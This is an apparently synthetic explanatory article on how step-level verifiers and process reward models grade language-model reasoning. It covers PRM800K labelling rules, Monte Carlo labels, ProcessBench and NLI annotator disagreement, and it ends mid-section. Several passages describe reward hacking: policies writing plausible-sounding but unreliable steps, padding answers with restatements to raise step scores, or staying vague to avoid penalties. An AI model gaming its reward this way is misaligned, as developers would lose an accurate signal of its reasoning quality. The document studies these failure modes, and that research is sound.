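# Who decides what counts as a verified reasoning step

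## What it means to grade reasoning step by step

Language models usually write out a chain of reasoning before they answer a hard question. Developers improve that reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, each attempt receives a score, and the model shifts towards the attempts that scored well. A score based only on the final answer is called an outcome reward, and one based on grades for separate parts of the reasoning is called a process reward. A step is a part that receives its own grade, such as a line, a sentence or a single claim. The verifier is whatever assigns the grade, and the policy is the language model being trained.

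Outcome rewards are easy to compute wherever an answer key exists, but they also reward bad arguments that end in the right answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, pointed out that models trained on outcomes regularly produce such arguments in logical reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite a benchmark on which 51.8% of correct answers to olympiad-level problems had invalid reasoning behind them. A process reward can catch these cases and locate the mistake. However, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that step labels are expensive and that a policy may learn to write steps that sound correct while it becomes less reliable. The second problem is a form of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the quality of the reasoning does not.

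### How a grade changes the policy

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy writes a group of answers, 64 of them in that paper. The verifier scores each one, and a short calculation turns each score $r_i$ into an "advantage" $A_i$, using the group's average score $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ of its scores:

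$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers and only the first passes, so the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The first answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. Training then makes the words of the first answer more likely and those of the other three less likely.

With an outcome reward, every word of an answer gets the same advantage, including the words of a pointless or mistaken line. With a process reward, the verifier scores each step, and each score is adjusted by comparing it with the average over all steps in the group. A word's advantage is the sum of the adjusted scores for its own step and all later steps, so an opening line also gets credit for the good steps that follow it.

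Each answer's advantage is measured relative to its group, so if all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that before training, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters scored zero on every sampled answer for 45.6% of the problems in one hard mathematics set and 82.9% in a harder one. This is a practical argument for process rewards, which can still distinguish between two answers that end wrong when one has much better steps.

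The calculation also doesn't test whether the verifier was right. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers* and note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes. A false acceptance occurs when the verifier passes a step or an answer that should fail, as when a language model acting as judge approves a response consisting of a single colon. A false rejection occurs when the verifier fails something that should pass, as when a string-matching program rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". On one set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances, while a language-model verifier produced 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances. The technology doesn't determine either pattern. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier leans toward false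 acceptances or false rejections depends on what it checks and who built it.

### Four kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier is a person who reads each step and labels it according to written instructions. People are too slow to grade steps during a training run, so developers often train a process reward model on human labels and use it to do the grading. The best-known set of these labels, PRM800K, covers about 800,000 steps.

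An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether a reader who accepts the first should accept the second. Researchers call this task natural language inference, or NLI. When the model grades a reasoning step, the step is the second text, and the first might be the question, a retrieved document or the earlier steps.

A search-based fact check extracts claims from the answer, looks for documents that bear on them, and compares the two.

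Before a formal proof checker such as Lean can check a step, a person or program must translate it into a formal language. The checker then accepts the step only if it follows from the stated premises by fixed rules. As Gupta and Joshi point out, Lean certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement. It does not check whether that statement matches the original problem.

These kinds mix in practice. For instance, a language model may do the comparing in a fact check, and its instructions then become part of the verifier. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *Process Reward Models That Think* that changing a few words in the instructions could move a judge's score on a test of error-finding by up to 3 to 4 points.

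### The choices inside a step verifier

Someone has to decide where each step begins and ends. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show that when a program splits the text at blank lines, "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" can become one step and the equation it introduces the next, which leaves nothing to grade in the first. They instead have a language model divide the text by written rules that require each chunk to serve a single objective. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts after a roughly fixed amount of text and moves the cut to the next line break. The choice of boundary alone can change the reward. A five-sentence paragraph with one false sentence scores zero if it is graded as a single step, but four out of five if each sentence is graded separately.

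A step can also be true but useless. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to mark a step "neutral" if it is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and "positive" only if it also makes progress towards the solution. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish utility, which is whether a step contributes to the right answer, from coherence, which is whether earlier steps have established what it relies on. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing before it introduces the 42. They describe coherence as inherently subjective, and cite one annotation project that treated the statement that a part of something is present in that thing as a necessary step and another that treated it as unnecessary.

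The verifier also needs something to check against. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a step that puts Einstein's death in 1965. If the question gives the year as 1955, the step contradicts the question. If earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76, the step is a bad inference. If neither is given, the verifier can catch the error only by using an outside source or its own memory, and somebody has to choose which outside sources count.

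How much support a step needs, or sufficiency, is a separate choice from the source of that support. Some of the methods in Lee and Hockenmaier's survey pass a step only if the earlier steps entail it. Others pass it as long as nothing earlier contradicts it. A step that the earlier steps neither entail nor contradict therefore fails the first test and passes the second. When the verifier outputs a probability, the choice is where to set the cut-off. When Lightman and colleagues used a large process reward model to label data for smaller ones, they counted a step as incorrect if the model gave the negative label a probability above 20%, a threshold they call arbitrary.

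Some steps stay undecided, and Lightman and colleagues allowed the neutral label partly to postpone deciding how to treat them. The choice made little difference when their verifier selected among finished solutions. It picked a correct one for 78.2% of test problems with neutral steps counted as good, and 77.4% with them counted as bad. But a policy in training can adapt to the rule. If uncheckable steps are left out of the score, it can learn to avoid penalties by being vague. If they score zero, it can learn to avoid true statements that are hard to check. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) takes a middle course. It leaves steps with no applicable check out of the normalisation, scores failed checks zero, and gives no process reward to an answer with nothing to check.

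Last, the step grades have to become a reward. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses the proportion of correct steps, and also tries mixing it with the outcome reward:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1 - \lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

with $\lambda$ at 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. Other systems multiply the step scores together or take the lowest one. Multiplying penalises length: five steps at 0.95 each come to 0.77, twenty such steps to 0.36. The minimum is 0.95 in both cases, but it lets one bad grade sink a whole answer, and so in effect does the product. Agrawal and colleagues warn that a single biased step score can distort the reward for the entire response this way.

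### An example: voting in 1968

Consider the question: could an American born in January 1950 vote in the 1968 presidential election? A model answers in three steps.

1. The person was 18.
2. The voting age was 21.
3. So the person could not vote.

Step 1 is sound, since the election was in November. Step 2 needs a closer look because states set their own minimum voting ages until 1971, when the Twenty-sixth Amendment barred them from requiring an age above 18. Bayh (1971), in *Passage and Ratification of the Twenty-Sixth Amendment*, a Senate subcommittee report, records that voters lowered the age to 18 in Georgia in 1943 and in Kentucky in 1955. The minimum was 19 in Alaska, 20 in Hawaii and 21 in the other 46 states. So the person could vote in Georgia or Kentucky, given the usual registration requirements, but not in the other 48 states.

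Even this takes some care with sources. Bayh also counts nine states with voting ages under 21 before the amendment, three of them at 18, but that count includes changes made in 1970, which is too late for this question. The sources also conflict over Georgia's 1943 change. Annenberg Classroom's *Twenty-sixth Amendment Timeline* limits it to state and local elections. *The Twenty-Sixth Amendment and Reduction of the Voting Age (Part 2)* (2025), from CRS, the research service of the US Congress, describes it as covering federal elections too. The CRS version is more credible because it fits the constitutional position CRS describes, in which each state determined who could vote in both state and federal elections. A verifier that retrieved only the Annenberg page would get Georgia wrong.

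Suppose four verifiers check the three steps. Two of them use the same passage from a general encyclopedia. According to the passage, the amendment lowered the voting age from 21 to 18, and states had previously set their own minimum, usually 21.

| Verifier | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| General passage, ordinary reading | Pass | Pass |
| General passage, strict entailment | Not supported | Not supported |
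| Source on state law | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Logic checker, premises given | Not tested | Pass |

An ordinary reader would accept "typically 21" as close enough to "21", but a strict reader would not, because what is typical may not hold in this person's state. The source on state law gives counterexamples, so step 2 fails as a general statement and step 3 fails with it. The logic checker takes steps 1 and 2 as premises, adds the rule that nobody under the voting age can vote, and correctly confirms that step 3 follows. It reaches this result because whoever wrote the premises treated the voting age as one number for the whole country. If they had made it depend on the state, the checker could not have proved step 3 without a premise stating where the person lived.

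The choice of source can reverse the effect of training. Suppose the policy also writes a better answer in four steps: the person was 18; states set their own voting ages; Georgia and Kentucky had chosen 18; so the person could vote there. Let the reward be the share of steps that pass. Under the ordinary reading of the general passage, the first answer scores 3 out of 3, while the second scores 2 out of 4 because the passage doesn't mention Georgia or Kentucky. In a group of these two answers, the advantages are +1 and −1, so training pushes the policy toward the less accurate one. With the source on state law, the scores become 1 out of 3 and 4 out of 4, and the advantages switch.

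### Verifier errors and contested standards

Two different problems can look like verifier error. In the first, the verifier departs from a standard that everyone accepts. If it passes the claim that Kentucky's voting age was 21 in 1968, it is wrong, and a better source would fix the error. In the second, informed people disagree about the standard itself. A historian might write "the voting age was 21" about 1968 without expecting a correction, while an election lawyer might well refuse to sign a statement that said so. More searching will not settle that disagreement, since both already know that Georgia's voting age was lower.

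Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate errors from legitimate variation in entailment judgements. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of texts and wrote a reason for every label. At least a month later, each of them anonymously judged all the reasons, including their own. A label counted as an error if the people who had given it rejected all their own reasons for it. The remaining labels counted as legitimate variation, and there were quite a lot of them, with an average of 1.5 different labels per pair.

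One of their items shows how hard it is to tell an error from a valid reading. In the first text, the price of newspaper preprints (advertising inserts) is "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and in the second it is as much as $5. Two annotators thought the first text left open whether the second was true, since it gives only the low end. Another saw a contradiction but rejected that reasoning in the second round, although two of the other three annotators accepted it. So the contradiction label counts as an error if annotators judge their own reasons, but as a valid reading if their colleagues judge them.

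Whether a grader has falsely accepted or falsely rejected a step therefore depends on the standard someone has set. If "the voting age was 21" is acceptable shorthand for the rule in 46 states, rejecting step 2 under the strict reading was a false rejection. If the step has to hold for every American the question might cover, accepting it under the ordinary reading was a false acceptance.

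## Mathematics steps labelled by people, by later success and by a model

Developers get the step labels for a process reward model from paid readers, from a test of whether the solution can still reach the right answer, or from another language model. Even in mathematics, where a standard should be easiest to agree on because a sum comes out the same whoever does it, a person who labels the steps of a solution has to decide more than whether each line is true.

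### OpenAI's manual for labellers

OpenAI released PRM800K, a human-labelled set, in 2023, and researchers were still training on it in November 2026. Lightman and colleagues had a model built on GPT-4 write solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition-level mathematics problems, with one step per line. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, easy to verify and "appropriate in context", and positive if it also made progress. They marked all other steps negative.

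A correct step can still get a negative label if it is too hard to verify. The manual for the main phase of labelling, which OpenAI published with the data, gives labellers about 30 seconds to verify a step, or somewhat more if they are rusty on the topic. They may use a calculator, but if they want pencil and paper, the step counts as bad because the solver hasn't explained it well enough. They may look up a theorem if a quick Google search finds it, but a step that relies on a more obscure one counts as bad.

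This is a standard for explaining mathematics to a particular reader. A labeller would have to reject a compressed line of number theory even if a specialist might accept it at a glance. Training on such labels favours short steps and well-known theorems. OpenAI chose this standard, and the resulting preference may well suit a model whose work people have to check.

In the manual, the three labels are called Great, Okay and Bad. A step can be Great even if it heads in the wrong direction, as long as a smart person might have tried it, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from failed attempts. A step into an immediately obvious dead end is Bad, so the labeller has to judge how obvious a dead end was.

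Some of the manual's examples are borderline. To find the last digit of $2^{10000}$, a solver might list the powers of 2: 2 ends in 2, 4 in 4, 8 in 8, 16 in 6, 32 in 2 and so on. The labeller should rate the early lines Great because they build up the pattern. If the list continues, the solver is stalling, and the labeller should switch to Okay somewhere between $2^6$ and $2^{10}$, so two labellers could switch at different lines and both be following the manual.

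In another example, a solver misses a case. The solver rewrites $x^2 + x = 0$ as $x(x+1) = 0$, writes that if $x$ is not 0 we can divide by $x$ to get $x + 1 = 0$, and answers $x = -1$. The division step is Great because nothing in it is wrong, or perhaps Okay because it leaves the reader unsure what happens when $x$ is 0. The final answer is Bad because the solver never dealt with that case, although a teacher might reasonably have penalised the line where the solver dropped the case instead.

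The manual leaves other ratings to the labeller's judgment. Writing out the definition of $n!$ is Great if remembering it is the first step towards a solution, and Okay if everybody knows it already. The line "Hey, listen, this was great!" is Okay or Bad depending on how the labeller feels about the tone. Labellers don't have to be fully systematic about these cases. For anything the manual doesn't cover, they can choose "Unsure", and the researchers review the step and update the instructions.

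The researchers also decided who could apply the manual. Before the main phase, each labeller answered 30 screening questions on which the researchers had marked the steps that someone could reasonably call incorrect. Only labellers who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time were admitted. The researchers kept testing them during the work and removed those whose quality fell too far. The remaining labellers therefore agree with one another partly because of how they were selected.

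### What the labellers saw and where they stopped

Lightman and colleagues showed labellers the correct final answer to each problem because it can help them clear up their own misunderstandings. They withheld worked solutions to avoid biasing labellers towards one way of solving the problem.

This matters because most of the solutions were wrong. In the main phase, the researchers picked solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their current process reward model rated highly, since these had to contain at least one mistake the model had missed. Only 13.2% of the solutions in that phase reached the correct answer. A labeller who can see that the answer is wrong knows there is an error somewhere and looks for it. That probably helps with subtle mistakes, but it also means that labellers judged each step already knowing the outcome.

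Labelling stopped at the first negative step. In one published entry, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of $20!$ and 200,000. The labeller rated the first two steps neutral because they only describe a plan, and marked the third negative because it contains the false equation $200{,}000 = 2^5 \cdot 10^4$ (the right-hand side is 320,000). The labeller then rated some alternatives to the third step and stopped, so the rest of the solution, including a correct factorisation of $20!$, has no labels.

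Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling each solution at its first mistake, partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple. Both kinds of label then carry the same information about a correct solution, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect one. Stopping also kept the cost of labelling down. In a small first phase, labellers had chosen among alternative steps and carried on, and they often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that made little progress. Because labelling stopped at the first mistake, the labels contain little about how to recover from one.

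The neutral label largely disappeared when the researchers combined step grades into a score for the whole solution. As the previous section described, counting neutral steps as good gave slightly better results when they multiplied the step scores. When they used the lowest step score instead, counting neutral steps as bad did slightly better, with 77.8% of problems solved against 77.6%. They chose to multiply the scores and count neutral steps as good, so a step that only restates the problem counts as good, just as the key insight does.

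This does little harm when the scores are used to choose among finished solutions, because multiplying them penalises padding. It could matter a great deal under the rule in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, which rewards the share of correct steps. A solution with three good steps and one bad one scores 0.75, and adding four harmless restatements raises that to 0.875.

Lightman and colleagues used the process reward model only to pick the best of many solutions, and didn't train a policy on their grades. On recent exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. It still passed some bad steps. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five colours to Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The process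 reward model accepted a step that counted five ways for the bags to end up the same, one per colour. There are ten, because Bob then has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either.

### Labels from later success

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the labellers with a procedure that needs only problems with known answers. This is now usually called Monte Carlo labelling, after the general technique of estimating a quantity by random sampling. It works as follows:

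1. Take a solution and cut it off after step $t$.
2. Have a language model, the completer, finish the solution $k$ times from there.
3. Compare each final answer with the answer key.
4. Label the step according to how many of the answers are right.

In symbols, the score of step $t$ is

$$\hat{c}_t = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} J(r^{(i)}, a^*)$$

where $r^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th completed solution, $a^*$ is the correct answer, and $J$ is 1 if they match and 0 if not. A "soft" label uses this fraction directly. A "hard" label passes the step if at least one completion succeeds.

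The labels are good enough to train on. Reinforcement learning with *Math-Shepherd*'s step rewards raised the accuracy of the small open model Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. But the procedure measures whether the completer can still reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct.

A solution from the ProcessBench test set (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how human labels can differ from labels based on later success. The problem is to find the whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 for which $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. The correct answer is 152, but the solution gives 28. Human experts placed the first error in step 3, since $\cos(180^\circ - \theta)$ is actually $-\cos\theta$. Suppose a strong and a weak completer each try eight times to finish the solution from every step. The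 counts in the table are made up for illustration.

| Step | Experts | Strong completer | Weak completer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cosine repeats every 360° | Correct | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| 2. So cos 568° = cos 208° | Correct | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 3. cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°) | First error | 2 of 8 | Dropped |
| 4. cos(−28°) = cos 28° | Not labelled | 0 of 8 | Dropped |
| 5. So n = 28 | Not labelled | Dropped | Dropped |

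In two of its attempts from step 3, the strong completer checks the signs, finds that cos 208° is negative while cos 28° is positive, and starts again from step 2. Those two successes are enough for step 3 to pass, even though it is wrong. Step 4 fails instead, though it is a true statement about cosines. The weak completer makes the same mistake about symmetry every time it starts from step 2, so step 2 fails although it is correct. The training data excludes everything after the first failed step.

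With only eight attempts per step, chance also affects the label. If a completer repairs a particular error one time in ten, at least one attempt will succeed, and the wrong step will pass, with probability $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%. If it finishes a hard but sound solution one time in ten, a sound step will fail about 43% of the time.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared Monte Carlo labels with the human error locations in ProcessBench and found that the labels sometimes placed the error too early and sometimes too late. They placed it too early mostly on questions that the completer seldom solved. With a strong completer, they placed it too late mostly on questions that the completer usually solved, because it could repair an error and carry on. A better completer therefore marks fewer sound steps as wrong but may well let more wrong steps pass.

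Monte Carlo labelling needs no manual, but people still choose the completer, the answer key, the number of tries and how many successes a step needs to pass. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested every threshold from one to seven successes in eight tries. The process reward model did worse as the threshold rose, so they recommend passing a step on a single success.

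### Comparing the three sources of labels

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, then compared the three sources by training versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on Monte Carlo labels, on labels from a larger language model acting as judge, and on the human labels in PRM800K. They scored each version on two tests.

ProcessBench tests whether a grader can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there isn't one. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, gave them a broad definition of error that included invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications, and otherwise asked them to rely on their own expertise. Unlike OpenAI's labellers, these annotators received a worked reference solution,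 because without one even they hesitated over the harder problems.

A solution entered the test only if three of up to five annotators agreed on the location of the first error. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few annotators agreed. Among the remaining solutions that gave incorrect answers to the hardest problems, the first three annotators agreed only 47.8% of the time. The test therefore covers the steps that experts could agree on, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may come from the most difficult problems.

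Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions where the grader finds the right step, and the other is the share of flawless solutions it leaves alone. On the hardest subset, the model trained on PRM800K scored 29.8% and 86.3%, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 29.8 \times 86.3}{29.8 + 86.3} \approx 44.3$$

A grader that passes everything gets zero, however well it does on the flawless solutions.

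In the other test, best-of-8, a policy writes eight solutions to each problem and the grader picks one. The score is the percentage of picks with the right final answer.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
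| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

On ProcessBench, the model trained on human labels scored highest despite having the least training data. Most of its advantage came from hard problems. On grade-school problems, the model trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels did best, scoring 74.0 against 68.2 for the human-label model, but it scored only 19.8 on the hardest subset. There it accepted just 54.4% of flawless solutions. The model trained on the judge's labels accepted 95.4% of them but located the error in only 22.3% of the flawed solutions.

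On best-of-8, the same three models rank in the opposite order. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to best-of-8 rewarding right final answers, which policies often reach through bad reasoning. In ProcessBench, experts found a flawed step in 3.5% of solutions with right answers to grade-school problems and in about half of those to the hardest problems. A grader that misses the flaw keeps the point, but one that spots it and picks another solution may lose the point. On ProcessBench solutions with right answers and flawed steps, the model trained on PRM800K found the error 38.2% of the time on average, compared with 3.8% for the one trained on *Math-Shepherd* data.

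The two tests therefore set different standards for a good grader. Best-of-8 suits a developer who only wants more right answers, but it is a poor guide for choosing a process reward because it can favour a grader that no longer assesses the steps. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in several published models, which gave their lowest score to the last step, where the answer usually is, in more than 40% of solutions.

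The reversal shouldn't carry too much weight, because only one point separates the three models on best-of-8, and all of them do worse than a majority vote among the eight answers, which scores 66.2. The training data also differ in more than the labels. Qwen models wrote the solutions in the Monte Carlo and judge sets, and a Qwen model wrote the best-of-8 solutions, whereas PRM800K contains only a GPT-4 model's solutions to MATH problems. This may have helped the models trained on the Qwen sets on best-of-8. It also makes the ProcessBench result for human labels more impressive, since Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions in that test.

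Zhang and colleagues next kept only the solutions for which Monte Carlo labelling and the judge agreed on where the first error was, which was about 40% of the data. A model trained on this set did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on more data with the same filter, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 on best-of-8, ahead of the majority vote.

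Filtering by agreement clearly works, but it removes contested steps from the training data when the two methods disagree, and similar steps from the test when the experts disagree. The test score is therefore little evidence of how the grader handles such steps, which a policy in training will still write.

Monte Carlo labels can be better than the table suggests. Ding and colleagues divided each step's score by the share of attempts in which the completer solves the question from scratch, and capped the result at 1. If a model solves a question half the time from scratch and half the time from a given step, the step has not lowered its chance of success and scores 1. They also gave partial credit to steps shortly before the apparent error, since the labels tend to place it too late. With these and other changes, F1 on ProcessBench rose from 19.9 to 59.1, using labels from a model with only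 1.5 billion parameters.

### Whether a thought adds anything

OpenAI's labellers had to judge whether a step made progress, but the scoring rule ignored that judgement. In *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026), the same kind of judgement determines whether a step passes. The paper's system searches documents to answer factual questions rather than solving mathematics problems, but the audit of its labels is relevant to any grader that rewards useful steps.

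A language model, QwQ-32B, labelled each step good or bad under a written rubric. Steps are bad by default, and a thought that only restates the question or repeats earlier reasoning stays bad. Under OpenAI's manual, the same thought would be labelled Okay and count as a pass. Kim and colleagues also differed from OpenAI's manual by continuing to label steps after a mistake, because a policy can recover from a bad search with a better one.

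To check the labels, they had a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, grade about 500 of the steps under the same rubric. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

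| Type of step | Steps | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search query | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Thought | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

The two models agreed on 56% of thoughts, when chance alone would produce about 50% agreement. Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the fact that deciding whether a thought contains new and useful information is subjective. They consider the damage small because thoughts made up only 0.5% of their training labels.

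That defence works for their system but wouldn't apply to mathematics, where nearly every step is a thought. But many mathematical thoughts contain a calculation, and two graders should agree far more often on whether a calculation is right than on whether it was worth doing. The sample is also only 50 steps, so the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.4. And because the audit compares two models, it can't show which was closer to a person's judgement. In a separate check, the research team labelled the steps of 50 solutions by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of them, but they don't break that figure down by type of step.

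### Process reward models in late 2026

Specialised graders have become smaller without getting much better at finding errors. The Qwen team's largest process reward model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench in 2025. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) reports 75.8 with 14 billion parameters and 74.3 with 4 billion. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, scores 87.9 when asked to find the first error. The comparison in *GPRM* includes no frontier models from 2026, which would presumably do better still. On PRMBench, another test of step grading, the 14-billion-parameter model scores higher than o1-mini, 74.6 to 68.8.

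*GPRM* also gives the grader the rest of the solution. Most process reward models judge a step from only the question and the steps so far. But reasoning models often start on an approach that fails and then backtrack, and a grader without the later steps may mark the detour as the first error. In an analysis by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, graders without the later steps found the first error in 49.2% of cases and put it in the wrong place in 37.6%. With the rest of the solution, they put it in the wrong place in only 15.7%. A grader may therefore label the same step a mistake or a useful detour, depending on how much of the solution it is given. If the solution is already finished, this method doesn't require generating any more steps, but a system that grades steps during a search has to complete each candidate first.

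Part of the training data for *GPRM* comes from PRM800K, so OpenAI's 2023 manual still has some influence on what the new grader treats as an error.

Other developers have moved back towards using final answers. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), PRIME derives step rewards from outcome labels alone, so it needs no step labels, and it updates the reward model as the policy trains. The resulting grades are not very good at locating errors. Two 2025 graders built on this idea scored about 31 on ProcessBench in tests by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues. Posterior GRPO, a method for code, rewards good reasoning only if the final program works. This stops a policy from earning rewards for steps that look good but lead to a failed program, but it also gives no credit for the better of two failed attempts. Giving that credit was one of the main reasons for grading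 steps. Formal proof checkers avoid much of the argument over what counts as a valid step, provided that someone can translate the step faithfully into formal language.

There is still little direct evidence on whether step rewards train better policies than outcome rewards. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* found that training on step rewards alone led to accuracy in mathematics about 10 points higher than training on outcome rewards alone, but that step rewards could also make the reasoning less stable. The experiment used a model with half a billion parameters, one training run per method and 45 test problems, so the difference is only four or five problems.

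## How far people agree that a text supports a claim

Most reasoning steps outside mathematics contain no calculation to repeat, so a verifier usually checks whether a text, such as an encyclopedia article or a medical paper, supports the step. Developers train and test these verifiers on pairs of texts that people have labelled, but people agree on the labels less than one might expect.

### What a typical reader would infer

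The standard definition of entailment comes from a 2005 competition for language software. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) defines a text T as entailing a hypothesis H if, "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". Formal semantics has a much stricter definition, which requires H to be true in every possible situation in which T is true.

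Dagan and colleagues wanted a relation between text and claim that would be useful for tasks like answering questions from news stories, where near-certainty is usually enough. Their annotators accepted that Yemen's national language is Arabic because a sentence called Yemen an Arab, Islamic and independent state. They also accepted that a cardinal died in 1993 because a text mentioned a shootout in May 1993 that killed him, though in theory he could have died of his wounds the next year.

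Under an earlier version of the definition, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), T entails H if people would typically infer the meaning of H from the meaning of T. The later wording gives likelihood a larger role. Both versions describe what readers would infer, which may differ from what they would be justified in inferring. If most readers would make the same mistaken inference, it counts as entailment, and a policy rewarded for entailed steps can be rewarded for making it.

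Two people judged each pair in the competition. They agreed on about 80% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.6. The organisers discarded the other 20%, and one organiser then removed a further 13% that looked controversial. Three outside groups later judged some or all of the remaining pairs and agreed with 91% to 96% of the labels. Those figures are high partly because a third of the original pairs had been removed.

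The first competition had only two labels, true and false. Most later NLI datasets have three: entailment, contradiction and neutral, where neutral means the text doesn't settle whether the claim is true. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced the best known of these datasets, SNLI, with about 570,000 pairs. *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes how paid workers read an image caption and wrote one sentence for each label. A successor, MNLI, applied the same procedure to nine kinds of source, including fiction and telephone conversations.

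SNLI has a reputation for high agreement. *Probing the Natural Language Inference Task with Automated Reasoning Tools* (2020) reports that at least three of five raters chose the same label for 98% of the pairs selected for validation, which is a lenient standard. With three labels, five raters fall short of it only when they split two, two and one, and raters choosing at random would meet it 63% of the time.

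### What counts as not enough information

The fact-checking dataset *FEVER* (2018) has similar labels, called "Supports", "Refutes" and "Not Enough Information", but the verifier must first find the evidence in Wikipedia. According to *CFEVER* (2024), which introduced a Chinese counterpart, FEVER contains 185,445 claims, which annotators made by altering sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. In a second round, annotators labelled the claims and picked out the evidence.

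Whether a text gives enough information to support a claim depends on what the reader is allowed to assume. Dagan and colleagues told annotators to assume common background knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive, but not highly specific knowledge, such as the price Yahoo paid for the search company Overture. Most facts fall between the two. One of their texts says that Israel's Prime Minister, Ariel Sharon, visited Prague. The table shows how three claims about this text would be judged under different rules. The last two claims were made up for illustration.

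| Claim | Text alone | With common knowledge | With an encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Sharon visited the Czech Republic | Not enough information | Supported | Supported |
| Sharon visited Franz Kafka's birthplace | Not enough information | Depends on the reader | Supported |

None of the three readers has misunderstood the text. They differ only in what they may add to it.

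Researchers argued from the start about how much world knowledge a reader may use when judging whether a text supports a claim. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) recounts that Annie Zaenen and colleagues wanted the task definition to specify this. Christopher Manning replied that the task should feel natural to untrained people, and that software should model the inferences people make in practice. The field mostly followed Manning. Minimal instructions made it cheap to collect hundreds of thousands of labels, but left each worker to decide how much background knowledge to use.

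In FEVER, the label also depends on how thoroughly the annotators searched for evidence. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) acknowledges that annotators had to trade speed against finding all the evidence. When a system in the competition retrieved evidence that was missing from the dataset, annotators reviewed it and the organisers added it to the test set. So "not enough information" sometimes means only that an annotator stopped searching. If a process reward gives no credit to steps with this label, a policy can go unrewarded for a true statement because an annotator had limited time.

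### Testing whether disagreement is noise

When annotators disagree, dataset builders usually take a majority vote. This makes sense if there is one right answer that people sometimes miss through carelessness, but less sense if careful readers understand the text differently.

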